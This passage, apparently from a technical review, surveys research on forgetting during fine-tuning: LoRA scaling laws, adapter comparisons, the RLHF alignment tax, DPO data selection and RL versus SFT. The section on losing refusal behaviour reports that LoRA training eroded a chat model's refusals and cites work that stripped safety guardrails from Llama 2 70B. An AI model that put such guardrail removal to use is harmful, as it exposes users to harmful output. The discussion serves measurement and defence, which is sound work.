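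A low rank therefore limits one aspect of the change but not its size. Someone training a model on code with well-chosen settings can reasonably expect LoRA to cause less forgetting than full fine-tuning, but that expectation is unreliable in other cases.

### Predicting forgetting from the fine-tuning loss

If forgetting depends mainly on how much a model has learned, it should be predictable from the fine-tuning loss. Kalajdzievski (2024) tested this in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* by training Llama 2 7B chat with LoRA on two datasets. One was OpenOrca, which contains instructions with answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The other was a set of news articles from September 2023, after Llama 2's release. Each run lasted 260 updates, and the LoRA rank varied between runs from 8 to 256.

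Kalajdzievski measured forgetting on text from Wikipedia. The measure, L_f, is the usual loss for predicting the next token, except that the original model's prediction takes the place of the real next token. It rises whenever the tuned model departs from the original, whether or not the original was right. Plotted against the fine-tuning loss L_ft, the results fell close to a straight line:

**L_f ≈ a − b · L_ft**

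Here a and b are constants fitted to each training set. Because b is positive, forgetting rises as the fine-tuning loss falls. The line accounted for 94.5% of the variance in forgetting for OpenOrca and 97.4% for the news articles. Runs at different ranks lay on roughly the same line.

The scaling law itself describes how forgetting grows with P, the number of parameters trained, and N, the number of updates. Kalajdzievski found that it follows a shifted power law in both. For a single quantity x, such a law has the form

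**L_f = s + k · xᵖ**

where s, k and p are constants. The shift s is necessary because even an untouched model has an L_f above zero, as it is never fully certain of its own predictions. For LoRA, P is proportional to the rank. The straight line above ties the two findings together: P and N affect forgetting mainly through how far they lower the fine-tuning loss.

Kalajdzievski concludes from this that neither stopping early nor changing the number of trained parameters can avoid forgetting. Stopping a run early reduces forgetting, but the model also learns less, so it is at an earlier point on the same line. Suppose a rank-8 run needs 250 updates to reach some loss and a rank-64 run needs 100. The line predicts about the same forgetting for both, so picking the shorter run wouldn't help a developer who needs that loss.

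Kalajdzievski's analysis covers only the period before overfitting, and early stopping clearly can help after that. In Biderman and colleagues' maths instruction runs, full fine-tuning reached its best GSM8K score after four passes through the data. Forgetting generally worsened with longer training, so continuing for up to sixteen passes risked general ability without improving on that score. Yang and colleagues' optimiser results are another reason to be cautious about applying the law widely. On MedQA, though not on the other three benchmarks, switching from gradient descent to Adam increased learning and reduced forgetting. That couldn't happen if a single line related forgetting to learning for all training methods, although Yang and colleagues counted answers and didn't measure forgetting as Kalajdzievski did. The law is probably best read as a description of LoRA under one training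 recipe.

Kalajdzievski also gives an example in which average accuracy hides some of what a model lost. After training on 6,400 OpenOrca examples, the model's accuracy on ARC-Challenge fell from 54.1% to 52.0%, but it gave a different answer from the original model on 32.8% of the questions. Kalajdzievski counts all of these as changes in correctness, which is an overestimate because some answers must have changed from one wrong option to another. Given the 2.1-point fall in accuracy, at most about 17.5% of the questions can have gone from right to wrong.

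### Other types of adapter

LoRA is only one way to train a small number of parameters. *PEFT-Arena* (Huang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared a range of adapters on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, training each model on mathematics or medicine. Its general score averages results on following precise instructions, answering factual questions and solving hard reasoning tasks.

OFT multiplies the original weights by matrices that rotate without stretching. PiSSA is a version of LoRA that starts from the largest components of the original weight matrix. VeRA freezes its random low-rank matrices and trains only scaling factors around them. The table shows changes in percentage points after supervised training on maths.

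| Method | Qwen: maths | Qwen: general | Llama: maths | Llama: general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | +15.33 | −12.74 | +6.27 | −13.20 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | +7.17 | −7.75 | −3.56 | −16.46 |
| LoRA, rank 16 | +9.57 | −12.06 | −2.66 | −15.48 |
| LoRA, rank 32 | +10.07 | −8.76 | −1.73 | −15.83 |
| OFT, block size 32 | +11.63 | −2.60 | +2.97 | −12.30 |
| PiSSA, rank 8 | +9.23 | −22.19 | −26.96 | −45.95 |
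| VeRA, rank 256 | +4.13 | +0.28 | +1.17 | −6.23 |

(For VeRA on Qwen the paper prints a general change of +0.38, but its own scores differ by 0.28.)

LoRA learned less than full fine-tuning on both Qwen and Llama. It forgot somewhat less on Qwen but more on Llama, where every rank tested, including 4, left the model worse at maths than before training and lost more general ability than full fine-tuning did. Different training settings might have improved LoRA's results on Llama. Training few parameters does not by itself prevent forgetting, since PiSSA trained about 12 million of Llama's 3.2 billion parameters and lost 46 points.

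OFT has the best balance in the table, and Huang, Peng and colleagues rate it the strongest adapter overall under supervised training. But its result on Qwen seems fragile. Doubling the block size from 32 to 64 raised the general loss from 2.60 points to 11.00, while the gain in maths slipped to 10.93. A smooth trade-off wouldn't produce such a jump, so some of OFT's success at block size 32 may be luck.

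Qwen's general score also stayed intact after medical training with VeRA, but its score on the medical questions fell by 17.85 points. A model's general average can evidently remain stable while it gets much worse at the subject it was trained on.

The comparison also includes IA³, which leaves the weights alone and multiplies activations by learned factors, so it is close to steering. After maths training on Qwen it lost only 2.26 points of general ability, but its maths score slipped by 0.17 points too. Low forgetting is unimpressive when the method has taught the model nothing. (IA³'s maths results for Llama match its medical results for Qwen to the second decimal, which looks like a copying error, so they are best left aside.)

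### A fall to almost zero

The largest losses come from a model that handles pictures as well as text. Liao, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *AWARe*, trained LLaVA-v1.5-7B on IconQA, a set of questions about abstract diagrams, then tested it on four kinds of visual question that its earlier training had covered.

| Method | OKVQA | OCRVQA | GQA | TextVQA | IconQA (new task) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
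| Original model | 57.99 | 66.20 | 61.93 | 58.23 | 23.18 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.46 | 80.15 |
| LoRA | 45.06 | 48.40 | 49.22 | 36.47 | 63.65 |
| AWARe | 56.95 | 65.10 | 60.83 | 57.66 | 86.92 |

Liao and colleagues attribute the collapse under full fine-tuning to overfitting. The zeros probably came from the model no longer giving acceptable answers to anything except diagram questions, rather than from a simple loss of knowledge. GQA includes many yes-or-no questions, so a model that ignored the picture should still score well above zero if it answered in the right form. Kalajdzievski cites earlier work in which language models trained on a task with a fixed output format then failed at other tasks, such as question answering, even when shown examples.

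The full fine-tuning run may also have been a poor one. When Liao and colleagues trained the same model to write captions, full fine-tuning again reduced the older scores to almost nothing, and the resulting model wrote worse captions than the one trained with LoRA (95.59 against 110.27 on the standard caption measure). These figures are better evidence of how badly full fine-tuning can go than of its usual results.

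After training on IconQA, LoRA kept 73% of the earlier scores on average but learned less than full fine-tuning. DoRA, a LoRA variant that separates the size of a weight change from its direction, kept 85% and scored 84.48 on IconQA, making it another method that forgot less and learned more than full fine-tuning.

Liao and colleagues propose a remedy called AWARe. It runs the original model on a few hundred examples, finds the outputs that respond most strongly, and freezes the weights behind the top 30% of them. Training can then change only the remaining weights in parts of the attention layers and in the connector between the image and language networks. The model trained this way averaged 60.13 on the four older tasks, which is 98.4% of the original model's 61.09. The choice of what to freeze matters, since freezing a random 30% gave an average of 49.94.

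### Losing the habit of refusing

Chat models learn to refuse harmful requests through training, and more training can weaken this behaviour. Sabbaghi and colleagues' warning about small updates after RLHF applies to adapters too. Kalajdzievski's sample outputs include some from Llama 2 chat after LoRA training on the news articles. The model had lost safety behaviour on requests from AdvBench, a collection of harmful instructions, although the articles had no obvious connection with such requests and nobody had set out to make the model less safe.

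Sample outputs prove that this can happen, but they are weak evidence of how often it does. Kalajdzievski also cites Lermen and colleagues (2023), who used LoRA to remove the safety guardrails of the much larger Llama 2 70B chat. They trained it on adversarial data for that purpose, so their result shouldn't be used to predict what happens when a retailer fine-tunes a model on conversations about ovens.

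None of the general benchmarks described so far tests refusal. HellaSwag and MMLU scores could hold steady while the model began to comply with requests it used to refuse, and users might at first see the change as greater helpfulness. To detect it, a developer would need to test the model on a fixed list of harmful requests before and after training and count the changes item by item, as Yang and colleagues did for exam questions. The list should probably include harmless requests too, because otherwise a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score.

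### The price of protecting old knowledge

Several remedies try to work out which weights the old abilities depend on and hold those in place. Sliwa and colleagues' version, LaLoRA, applies the idea to the adapter alone. Before training, they run the model on one small batch from each of a few datasets that stand in for its old knowledge. For every adapter weight they compute the gradient of the log-probability of the correct answers, square it, and add up the squares. The total, Dᵢ, is large if a small change to weight i would noticeably alter those answers. Training then minimises

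**L = L_new + λ · Σᵢ Dᵢ(θᵢ − μᵢ)²**

L_new is the loss on the new task, θᵢ is the weight's current value, μᵢ is its value before training, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. L2SP, which Mukhoti and colleagues tried on CLIP, charges the same price for moving any weight. LaLoRA charges more for the ones that matter to old knowledge. (In LoRA the matrix B starts at zero, which makes the gradient for A zero at that point, so the formula as written puts the whole penalty on B.)

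Sliwa and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on GSM8K with three random seeds and measured forgetting on the same three general tests as Biderman and colleagues. They report two settings of λ, one that favours old knowledge and one that favours new learning. They compare both with a uniform penalty on all adapter weights and with MIGU, an earlier method that updates only the parameters whose outputs are large.

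| Method | Old knowledge | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA without a penalty | 60.9% ± 0.9 | 24.8% ± 0.7 |
| LaLoRA, favouring old knowledge | 64.9% ± 0.1 | 24.0% ± 1.7 |
| LaLoRA, favouring new learning | 63.5% ± 0.4 | 25.3% ± 2.3 |
| Uniform penalty, favouring old knowledge | 65.7% ± 0.0 | 18.4% ± 3.6 |
| Uniform penalty, favouring new learning | 63.3% ± 0.4 | 24.8% ± 1.4 |
| MIGU, favouring old knowledge | 63.8% ± 0.3 | 25.3% ± 1.1 |

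At the protective setting, LaLoRA kept 4.0 points more old knowledge than plain LoRA but scored 0.8 points lower in maths. The gain in retained knowledge is well outside the variation between seeds, but the drop in maths isn't, so the true drop could be nothing or a couple of points.

LaLoRA's lead over simpler methods is smaller than its lead over plain LoRA. When set to favour learning, LaLoRA did about as well as the uniform penalty, and MIGU matched it on maths while keeping slightly more old knowledge. Knowing which weights matter helps mainly when the developer wants strong protection against forgetting. In that setting, the uniform penalty kept 0.8 points more old knowledge than LaLoRA but scored 6.4 points lower on maths than plain LoRA.

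Sliwa and colleagues computed the penalty from the same three datasets they used to measure forgetting, which gives the method an advantage it might not have in practice. To check this, they also computed the penalty from one dataset at a time, and the penalty from WinoGrande alone still reduced forgetting on all three. This is somewhat reassuring, but all three datasets are multiple-choice tests of reasoning in English.

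Yang and colleagues' method freezes every parameter whose update would raise the loss on answers the model already has right, but it protected answers less well when they were unavailable during training. On MedQA, the model lost none of its 568 known answers when all of them were available. When only half were available, it lost 11.6% of the other half, compared with 50.4% for ordinary fine-tuning and 20.4% for a model that rehearsed the available half. AWARe held up better in a similar check. Liao and colleagues chose the frozen weights using MMMU, a general benchmark separate from the four older tasks, and the model still kept 97.4% of its earlier scores.

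These methods need examples of whatever the developer wants to keep, or of something close to it. To preserve a model's French and its refusal of harmful requests, the developer would presumably have to include examples of both when choosing which weights to protect.

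## Capability measurements during RLHF and other reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning has a mixed record on forgetting. Early RLHF made models worse at translation and reading comprehension, but two papers from 2025 found that models trained by reinforcement learning forgot far less than models trained by SFT, and sometimes showed no measurable forgetting. These studies differ in what they rewarded and what they compared the trained model with, so their results conflict less than they seem to.

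### What RLHF maximises

RLHF trains its reward model r on preference data, in which people have marked the better of two answers to a prompt x. Developers usually assume that the model's scores predict these choices by the Bradley–Terry formula:

**P(a₁ beats a₂) = exp(r(x, a₁)) / [exp(r(x, a₁)) + exp(r(x, a₂))]**

Two answers with equal scores each win half the time, and an answer that leads by one point wins 73% of the time. The reward model is trained to assign the scores that make the recorded choices most likely.

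Next, the language model writes its own answers to a set of prompts, and the reward model scores them. Researchers call the language model a policy and write it π, with π₀ for the model before RLHF. Training adjusts π to maximise

**average r(x, a) − β · KL[π ‖ π₀]**

The KL divergence here is the average of log(π(a|x)/π₀(a|x)) over the answers that π writes. It is zero if the two models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as π gives more probability to answers that π₀ rarely writes. The coefficient β sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence.

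Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, give the known formula for the policy that maximises this objective:

**π\*(a|x) = π₀(a|x) · exp(r(x, a)/β) / Z(x)**

Z(x) only makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the kitchen appliance retailer gives polite answers a reward of 1 and all others 0, and the starting model is polite 20% of the time. With β = 1, the weight on polite answers becomes 0.2 × e ≈ 0.54 and the weight on the rest stays at 0.8, so the best policy is polite about 40% of the time. A lower β allows more politeness and more drift from the starting model.

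| β | Polite answers under the best policy | KL divergence from the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29% | 0.02 |
| 1 | 40% | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 65% | 0.47 |
| 0.2 | 97% | 1.45 |

The formula rescales the original model's probabilities. If π₀ was three times as likely to write one polite answer as another, and both get the same reward, π\* keeps that ratio. But the penalty compares the two models only on the training prompts, so if those are all English questions about ovens, the objective doesn't directly protect the model's French.

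Developers can't lower β as far as they like. Lin and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the classic algorithm for this stage, and got higher rewards as they lowered β from 0.3 to 0.05. Below 0.05, training collapsed before it reached the best reward. Typically, the model suddenly refused to answer or replied in incomplete sentences.

### The alignment tax in early RLHF

In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues greatly reduced InstructGPT's alignment tax, which included losses in reading comprehension and translation, by mixing pretraining text into RLHF. In the notation above, this adds a term to the objective:

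**average r(x, a) − β · KL[π ‖ π₀] + λ · average log π(pretraining text)**

The λ term rewards the model for still predicting ordinary text well. This is rehearsal, a defence against forgetting that Mukhoti and colleagues also tried on CLIP. It requires the pretraining data, which OpenAI had and most people who adapt a model do not.

Lin and colleagues tracked the alignment tax while training OpenLLaMA-3B, a small model with public pretraining data. They first fine-tuned it on chat conversations and then applied RLHF with preference data on helpfulness and harmlessness. Their baseline is the model after chat fine-tuning, so the tax they report comes from RLHF alone. The main experiments used rejection sampling fine-tuning instead of PPO. In each of ten rounds, the current model generated 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts, and the team fine-tuned it on the answer to each prompt that the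 reward model scored highest.

As the reward rose, scores on translation and reading comprehension kept falling, while scores on common-sense questions rose at first and then fell. A developer who had tested only common sense early in training would have reported that RLHF improved the model's general abilities.

### Averaging the models from before and after RLHF

Lin and colleagues tried many ways of reducing the tax, including stopping early, penalising changes to the weights, training with LoRA, and penalising changes to the outputs. These all reduced the tax, but they reduced the reward as well. The best trade-off came from a much simpler method, which is to average the weights from before RLHF (θ₀) with those from after it (θ):

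**θ_avg = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ = θ₀ + α(θ − θ₀)**

Averaging scales the weight update by α, as the right-hand side shows, much as Xu and colleagues did with their multiplier m. A developer can try many values of α after a single training run. At a given reward, the averaged models generally kept more of their ability in reading comprehension, translation and common sense than models protected by other methods. A stronger KL penalty during PPO helped only partly, and its trade-off between reward and retained abilities was clearly worse than that of averaging.

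Rehearsal worked less well here than one might expect from the InstructGPT result. Even with four times as much pretraining text as RLHF data, it beat averaging only on reading comprehension and did worse on translation and common sense. By the paper's token counts, the replayed text was 1.6 billion of the 1.2 trillion pretraining tokens, or about 0.13% (the paper reports 0.03%). Such a small sample probably contains few examples of many abilities worth keeping.

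Lin and colleagues argue that averaging the two models can improve performance on both jobs because the models rely on partly different features. Combining them helps where the tasks have something in common, as is likely in the early layers that represent words. Their mathematical argument covers only a simplified classifier, but an experiment supports it. Averaging only the first 8 of the model's 26 layers improved both the reward and the general scores.

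They therefore developed a version with a separate α for each third of the network. On Zephyr-7B-β, a larger model trained with a different preference method, this version raised reading comprehension from 37.47 to 38.93 and translation from 36.55 to 37.23. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the model's answers to a reference model's 9.32% of the time, up from 8.10%. The gains are modest, and without scores from before preference training, we can't tell how much of the alignment tax the method recovered.

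Lin and colleagues recommend α = 0.2 and report that it reduces the alignment tax without hurting alignment. With the formula as printed, this value would put 80% of the weight on the model from before RLHF, so it would be surprising that no alignment was lost. The experiments may instead have put 80% on the model from after RLHF, so anyone applying the method should test a range of values.

### Forgetting depends on which preferences the model learns

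More recent work looks for the cause of the tax in the preference data. Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, define forgetting as the reference model's capability minus the trained model's:

**F = C(π_ref) − C(π_θ)**

C is the average score on five benchmarks: MMLU, ARC-Challenge, HumanEval, GSM8K, and IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions. A positive F is a loss. The alignment gain R is the rise in the percentage of test pairs for which the model gives the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one.

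They trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which does without a separate reward model. The formula for π\* can be turned round to express the reward through the policy's own probabilities. Putting that reward into the Bradley–Terry formula cancels Z(x) and leaves a loss for each pair:

**L = −log σ( β[ log(π(a_w)/π₀(a_w)) − log(π(a_l)/π₀(a_l)) ] )**

Here a_w is the preferred answer, a_l is the rejected one, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. DPO trains the model on a fixed set of these pairs, so the model doesn't generate any answers during training.

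Kim and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on helpfulness and harmlessness separately, with over 42,000 pairs for each. They compared training on all the pairs with training on a random 5% and on the 5% chosen by their method, BAlign. The table gives F and R in percentage points.

| Model and aim | All pairs: F | R | Random 5%: F | R | BAlign 5%: F | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
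| Llama, helpfulness | 5.35 | 3.76 | 2.09 | 3.16 | 0.86 | 4.61 |
| Llama, harmlessness | 5.42 | 8.67 | 1.08 | 7.00 | 0.93 | 10.82 |
| Qwen, helpfulness | 2.31 | 3.33 | 1.13 | 1.92 | 0.38 | 3.39 |
| Qwen, harmlessness | 1.49 | 8.06 | 0.70 | 3.46 | 0.13 | 8.37 |

Much of the improvement comes from training less, since picking pairs at random cut forgetting by at least half in every row. With three passes through the data in batches of 128, the full helpfulness set gives about 1,030 updates and 5% of it gives about 50. BAlign stands out more in the R columns, where it beat the full data set in all four cases, while random selection did worse than the full set in all four.

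In a separate experiment, Kim and colleagues kept the amount of data constant and sorted the pairs by reference margin, which is how much more probable, per token, the preferred answer is than the rejected one under the original model. They counted a large margin in either direction as risky, split the pairs into five equal groups by risk, and trained a separate Llama model on each. The lowest-risk group caused a loss of 0.08 points and an alignment gain of 3.33. The highest-risk group caused the largest loss, 3.48 points, and the smallest gain, 1.75. This contrasts with Kalajdzievski's LoRA runs, which had suggested that forgetting follows from how much a model learns.

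This is partly because DPO gives every pair the same weight at the start of training. The model has little to learn from a pair it already ranks correctly by a wide margin, but training on that pair still changes its parameters. When the model strongly favours the rejected answer, reversing its ranking requires a large change. BAlign avoids both kinds of pair, as well as pairs whose answers differ greatly in length. It also avoids pairs that share a lot of vocabulary with general benchmarks, although in the group experiment this overlap affected alignment gains and had no clear effect on forgetting.

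The smallest figures in the table could be due to chance. Qwen's average loss of 0.13 points after BAlign training on harmlessness includes a gain from solving two more of HumanEval's 164 problems. Without that benchmark, the average loss would be 0.47 points. Llama's much larger losses are harder to attribute to chance. After training on all the helpfulness pairs, it scored 9.87 points lower on following precise instructions and 8.64 points lower in maths. R measures how the model ranks existing answers, so it doesn't show whether people like the answers the model writes.

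### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

Reinforcement learning doesn't need human preferences if a program can check the answer. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, gave the model a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and compared this training with SFT. They trained Llama and Qwen models on instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. They measured the average drop in score across the two tasks not used for training, plus a maths benchmark and two safety tests.

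For SFT, the models learned from correct answers written by a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. For reinforcement learning, Chen and colleagues mainly used GRPO, in which the model writes a group of answers to each question and training favours those that score above the group's average. REINFORCE, an older algorithm, does not compare answers with a group average. The table shows the percentage points gained on the trained task, then the average drop on the others, where a negative value means improvement.

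| Model and trained task | SFT: gain / drop | REINFORCE: gain / drop | GRPO: gain / drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, IFEval | 25.2 / 27.8 | 17.8 / 7.7 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, MMLU | 11.1 / 38.5 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, Countdown | 25.5 / 36.4 | 7.5 / −0.8 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, IFEval | 24.2 / 5.6 | 5.7 / 2.9 | 17.0 / 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, MMLU | 9.4 / 14.6 | 6.4 / −0.6 | 8.4 / 0.2 |
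| Qwen 7B, Countdown | 10.4 / 29.2 | 11.9 / −0.1 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

On Countdown, and for Llama on MMLU, the model learned more with GRPO than with SFT, and GRPO caused no measurable forgetting. The IFEval rows are less clear-cut because the model also learned more with SFT there. The forgetting under SFT looks very high for a gain of about 10 points, and the learning rate may be part of the cause. In a related comparison, training at a tenth of the default learning rate reduced forgetting, but the model never reached the same accuracy on its new task, even with more training.

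Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, addressed the learning-rate problem by training dozens of models at different settings and comparing only the best trade-offs from each method. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on maths, chemistry questions or using software tools, and tested it on six unrelated benchmarks, including HellaSwag, MMLU and HumanEval. With GRPO, the benchmark scores stayed nearly flat as the model learned the new task. With SFT they fell, most sharply when the new task was maths, where even small gains came with large losses on the benchmarks. A robot-control model trained to pick up a can showed the same pattern on opening and closing drawers.

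The damage extended to the model's internal representations, not only the format of its answers. Shenfeld and colleagues compared how the original and trained models represented random Wikipedia paragraphs, using a similarity score with a maximum of 1. The GRPO model scored 0.94, and an SFT model with similar accuracy on the new task scored 0.56. SFT produced much the same trade-off in Qwen models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

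### Why a model's own answers cause less forgetting

Shenfeld and colleagues didn't use a KL penalty, so it can't explain their results. Chen and colleagues ran GRPO with the penalty (β = 0.05) and without it (β = 0), and found similar trade-offs except when they trained Llama models on IFEval.

Reinforcement learning can also push a model away from wrong answers, whereas SFT only shows it right ones. To test whether forgetting depends on this or on the source of the answers, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the chemistry task. GRPO and a simplified REINFORCE trained on the model's own answers, but only GRPO used the wrong ones. SFT and SimPO, a preference method similar to DPO, trained on answers collected in advance, and only SimPO used wrong ones. The two methods that trained on the model's own answers caused less forgetting, and using wrong answers made little difference.

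Shenfeld and colleagues argue that training on the current model's own answers, called "on-policy" data, reduces forgetting because it keeps the trained model close to the original in KL divergence. In their clearest test, they took a small network that had learned to classify digits and pictures of clothing, and trained it only to tell even digits from odd ones. Any even label counted as correct for an even digit. Reinforcement learning left the network free to spread its answers over all the even labels, as it had before. One version of SFT made it answer "0" for every even digit, which is just as correct but much further from the original network's answers.

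Across many runs of this experiment, a curve based on the KL divergence between the original and trained networks, measured only on the new task, accounted for 96% of the variance in how much the network forgot about clothing. The size of the weight changes accounted for 34% to 58%, depending on the measure, and changes in activations for 52% to 55%. For the language models, KL divergence accounted for 71%. KL divergence would be a convenient warning sign for a developer because measuring it doesn't require a list of everything the model could do before.

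Shenfeld and colleagues worked out which fully correct labelling of the digits was closest to the original network's answers. SFT on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning or any other method they tried. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to help by finding a solution close to the original network, not through any protection of its own. They also prove that, with rewards of 0 or 1 and some idealised assumptions about the model, reinforcement learning converges on the closest solution that is always correct.

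Chen and colleagues agree that on-policy data is what matters, but they found that the link between KL divergence and forgetting didn't always hold. They also had the original model write answers and used the correct ones for SFT, which caused severe forgetting. The simplest version of the theory predicts little forgetting here because, by a lemma in *RL's Razor*, filtering the model's answers this way gives the distribution closest to the model's own that is always correct. Perhaps the model fitted its limited sample of answers too closely and moved far from the distribution they came from. When Chen and colleagues collected fresh answers at the start of each pass through the data, Qwen models matched the accuracy of ordinary SFT and showed mild forgetting or none.

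Their own explanation starts from the fact that SFT and reinforcement learning minimise KL divergence in opposite directions. Lambert explains that, in practice, they differ in whether the training samples come from the target distribution or from the model itself. SFT has to cover every target answer, while reinforcement learning can settle on a few that work, so one would expect SFT to preserve more variety.

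Chen and colleagues simulated SFT and reinforcement learning with bell curves, measuring forgetting as lost overlap with an "old" peak. When the model was a single curve, it had to leave the old peak to reach the new one, and SFT forgot slightly less than reinforcement learning (0.64 against 0.70). When the model had two curves, reinforcement learning moved the spare one and left the other largely in place, while SFT lost 0.12 of the old overlap. A language model presumably has many more than two peaks, so the second case is closer to reality, but the simulation doesn't prove that language models behave the same way.

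### Less forgetting than SFT can still be a lot

The studies that reported favorable results for reinforcement learning didn't test RLHF. They used a different kind of reward from the alignment-tax studies, and they differ from the DPO experiments in both the kind of reward and the source of the answers.

| Study | Methods | Reward or preference signal | Answers used in training |
|---|---|---|---|
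| Ouyang and colleagues | PPO | Learned from people's rankings | The model's own |
| Lin and colleagues | Rejection sampling, PPO; also DPO | Learned from preferences; pairs for DPO | The model's own; collected in advance for DPO |
| Kim and colleagues | DPO | Preference pairs | Collected in advance |
| Shenfeld and colleagues | GRPO, REINFORCE | Correct or incorrect | The model's own |
| Chen and colleagues | GRPO, REINFORCE | Correct or incorrect | The model's own |

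Reinforcement learning can forget less than SFT and still have an alignment tax. The early RLHF studies measured this tax by comparing the trained model with its starting point, not with an SFT model that had learned the same preferences. But this difference in baselines can't be the full explanation. InstructGPT and OpenLLaMA also learned from their own outputs during RLHF and still lost abilities, so on-policy data is evidently not enough to prevent forgetting.

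The kind of reward may explain much of the rest. If a checker accepts 20% of the original model's answers, a policy can always be correct with a KL divergence from that model of only ln 5, or about 1.6, and moving further earns no extra reward. A reward model gives graded scores, so there is nearly always a slightly better answer to move towards. If the original model would write the highest-scoring answer once in a million attempts, a policy that always gives that answer has a KL divergence of about 13.8. Lin and colleagues' finding that the tax grew with the reward fits this account. So does Chen and colleagues' finding that Llama forgot most under reinforcement learning when the task was instruction following, the closest of their tasks to what RLHF teaches. However, none of these studies swapped a checker for a reward model while holding everything else constant, and their models and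 benchmarks differ. For instance, neither of the 2025 papers tested translation.

The encouraging results therefore apply to only part of the retailer's task. A program can check whether a reply states the right warranty period, but judging politeness requires something like a reward model, and training strongly for politeness could still cause an alignment tax.

DPO is the hardest method to rank by how much forgetting it causes. *RL's Razor* suggests that it should forget about as much as SFT, because it learns from answers collected in advance. However, Shenfeld and colleagues tested SimPO, which omits DPO's comparison with the original model from its loss, so their result may not apply to DPO. Lin and colleagues found that DPO caused a smaller alignment tax than the other RLHF methods they tried. Kim and colleagues found that scores can still fall by more than five points when an 8-billion-parameter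 model is trained on all the pairs, but they didn't run PPO or SFT on the same preferences.

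## Theory, internal analysis and attempts to recover what was lost

A model that scores lower on French after fine-tuning may have lost its French, or it may still have it but fail to use it. Benchmark scores can't distinguish these cases, though the gap between CLIP's zero-shot and linear-probe accuracy suggested that the distinction is real. Researchers try to tell them apart by looking inside fine-tuned networks or trying to restore the missing ability. It helps to understand first why training on one thing should disturb another.

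### Interference in two dimensions

Suppose one small part of the retailer's model decides whether to answer a request. It receives two numbers: how much the request sounds like a how-to question, and how harmful it is. It multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results. A positive score means "answer" and a negative score means "refuse". The weights start at (0, −1), so only harm affects the score.

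The retailer trains this part on "How do I clean my oven?", which has the activation (1, 0) and a score of 0, and sets a target score of 2. If the loss is half the squared error, one gradient step adds η(t − w·x)x to the weights, where x is the activation, w the weights, t the target and η the learning rate. With η = 1, the weights become (2, −1). The score of any other input x′ changes by

**η(t − w·x)(x·x′)**

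This is the error on the oven question times the overlap between the two activations (times η, which is 1 here).

| Request | Activation | Overlap with the oven question | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oven question | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Harmful how-to question | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | −0.8 | +0.4 |
| Harmful command | (0, 1) | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The training example had nothing to do with harm, but the model now answers a harmful question because its wording resembles the one about ovens. The model still refuses the harmful command, because it has no overlap with the oven question. The model can still detect harm, and the weight on harm is still −1, but the new weight overrides it in the harmful question.

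Large models have thousands of dimensions, and two random directions in such a space hardly overlap. Interference would be mild if a model stored every fact along its own random direction. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, study what happens when facts have something in common. They treat a fact as a key (the subject) that a network must map to a value (the answer), and write each key as

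**kᵢ = √α · μ + √(1 − α) · eᵢ**

Here μ is the same for all facts, eᵢ is random and specific to fact i, and α sets how much the keys share. Any two keys overlap by about α. Training on n new facts then moves the hidden state h_a of an old fact at the rate

**dh_a/dt = −(1/n) Σ_b (k_b·k_a) δ_b ≈ −α · δ̄**

where δ_b is the gradient of the loss on new fact b with respect to its hidden state, and δ̄ is the average of these gradients. This is the rule from the oven example, summed over many facts. The parts specific to single facts mostly cancel, so all the old facts shift by nearly the same vector.

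Palit and colleagues trained a two-layer network on 256 facts, with answers from a vocabulary of 32 tokens. They then trained it on 128 new facts whose answers all came from one half of that vocabulary. Recall of the old facts with answers in the other half fell to 17%. For 93% of those facts, however, the right answer still ranked first within its own half, because the new training had pushed that whole half down together. Removing the shared part of the weight update restored recall to 100%.

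As training continued on the new facts alone, some recall of the old facts returned. The network normalises each hidden state to a fixed length, so a large shared shift shrinks the parts that distinguish one fact from another. Once the network has learned the new facts individually, the shift interferes with them too, so training reverses it. Smaller changes that differ from fact to fact keep accumulating, however, and recall of the old facts slowly declines again. Removing the shared shift after about 1,000 steps raised recall from 55% to 91%, so some of the loss by then had a different cause.

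The shared shift adds the same vector to every old activation, as a steering vector does. A strong steering vector could in principle hide facts in the same way, without changing the weights.

### A mean-field model of LoRA

Koubbi, Hernandez and Boussard (2026), in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting In LoRA via Mean-Field Attention Dynamics*, ask how large a LoRA update can become before it disrupts what the original model represents. They study a model that has only self-attention, with a single attention head that is identical in every layer, because real language models are too complicated for the mathematics. They treat depth as time and tokens as particles that attract one another. "Mean-field" means that each token responds to a weighted average of all the tokens.

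Tokens gather into clusters as they pass through the layers. Koubbi and colleagues use the clusters' positions as a proxy for what the model represents, and count it as forgetting if an adapter moves them. They model the adapter's effect, but not the training that produces the adapter.

In the simplest case, all the tokens converge on the strongest direction u₁ of a symmetric attention matrix V. Let "gap" be the difference between the largest and second-largest eigenvalues of V, which measures how dominant u₁ is. The adapter adds ΔV to V, and the tokens still converge on a nearby direction if

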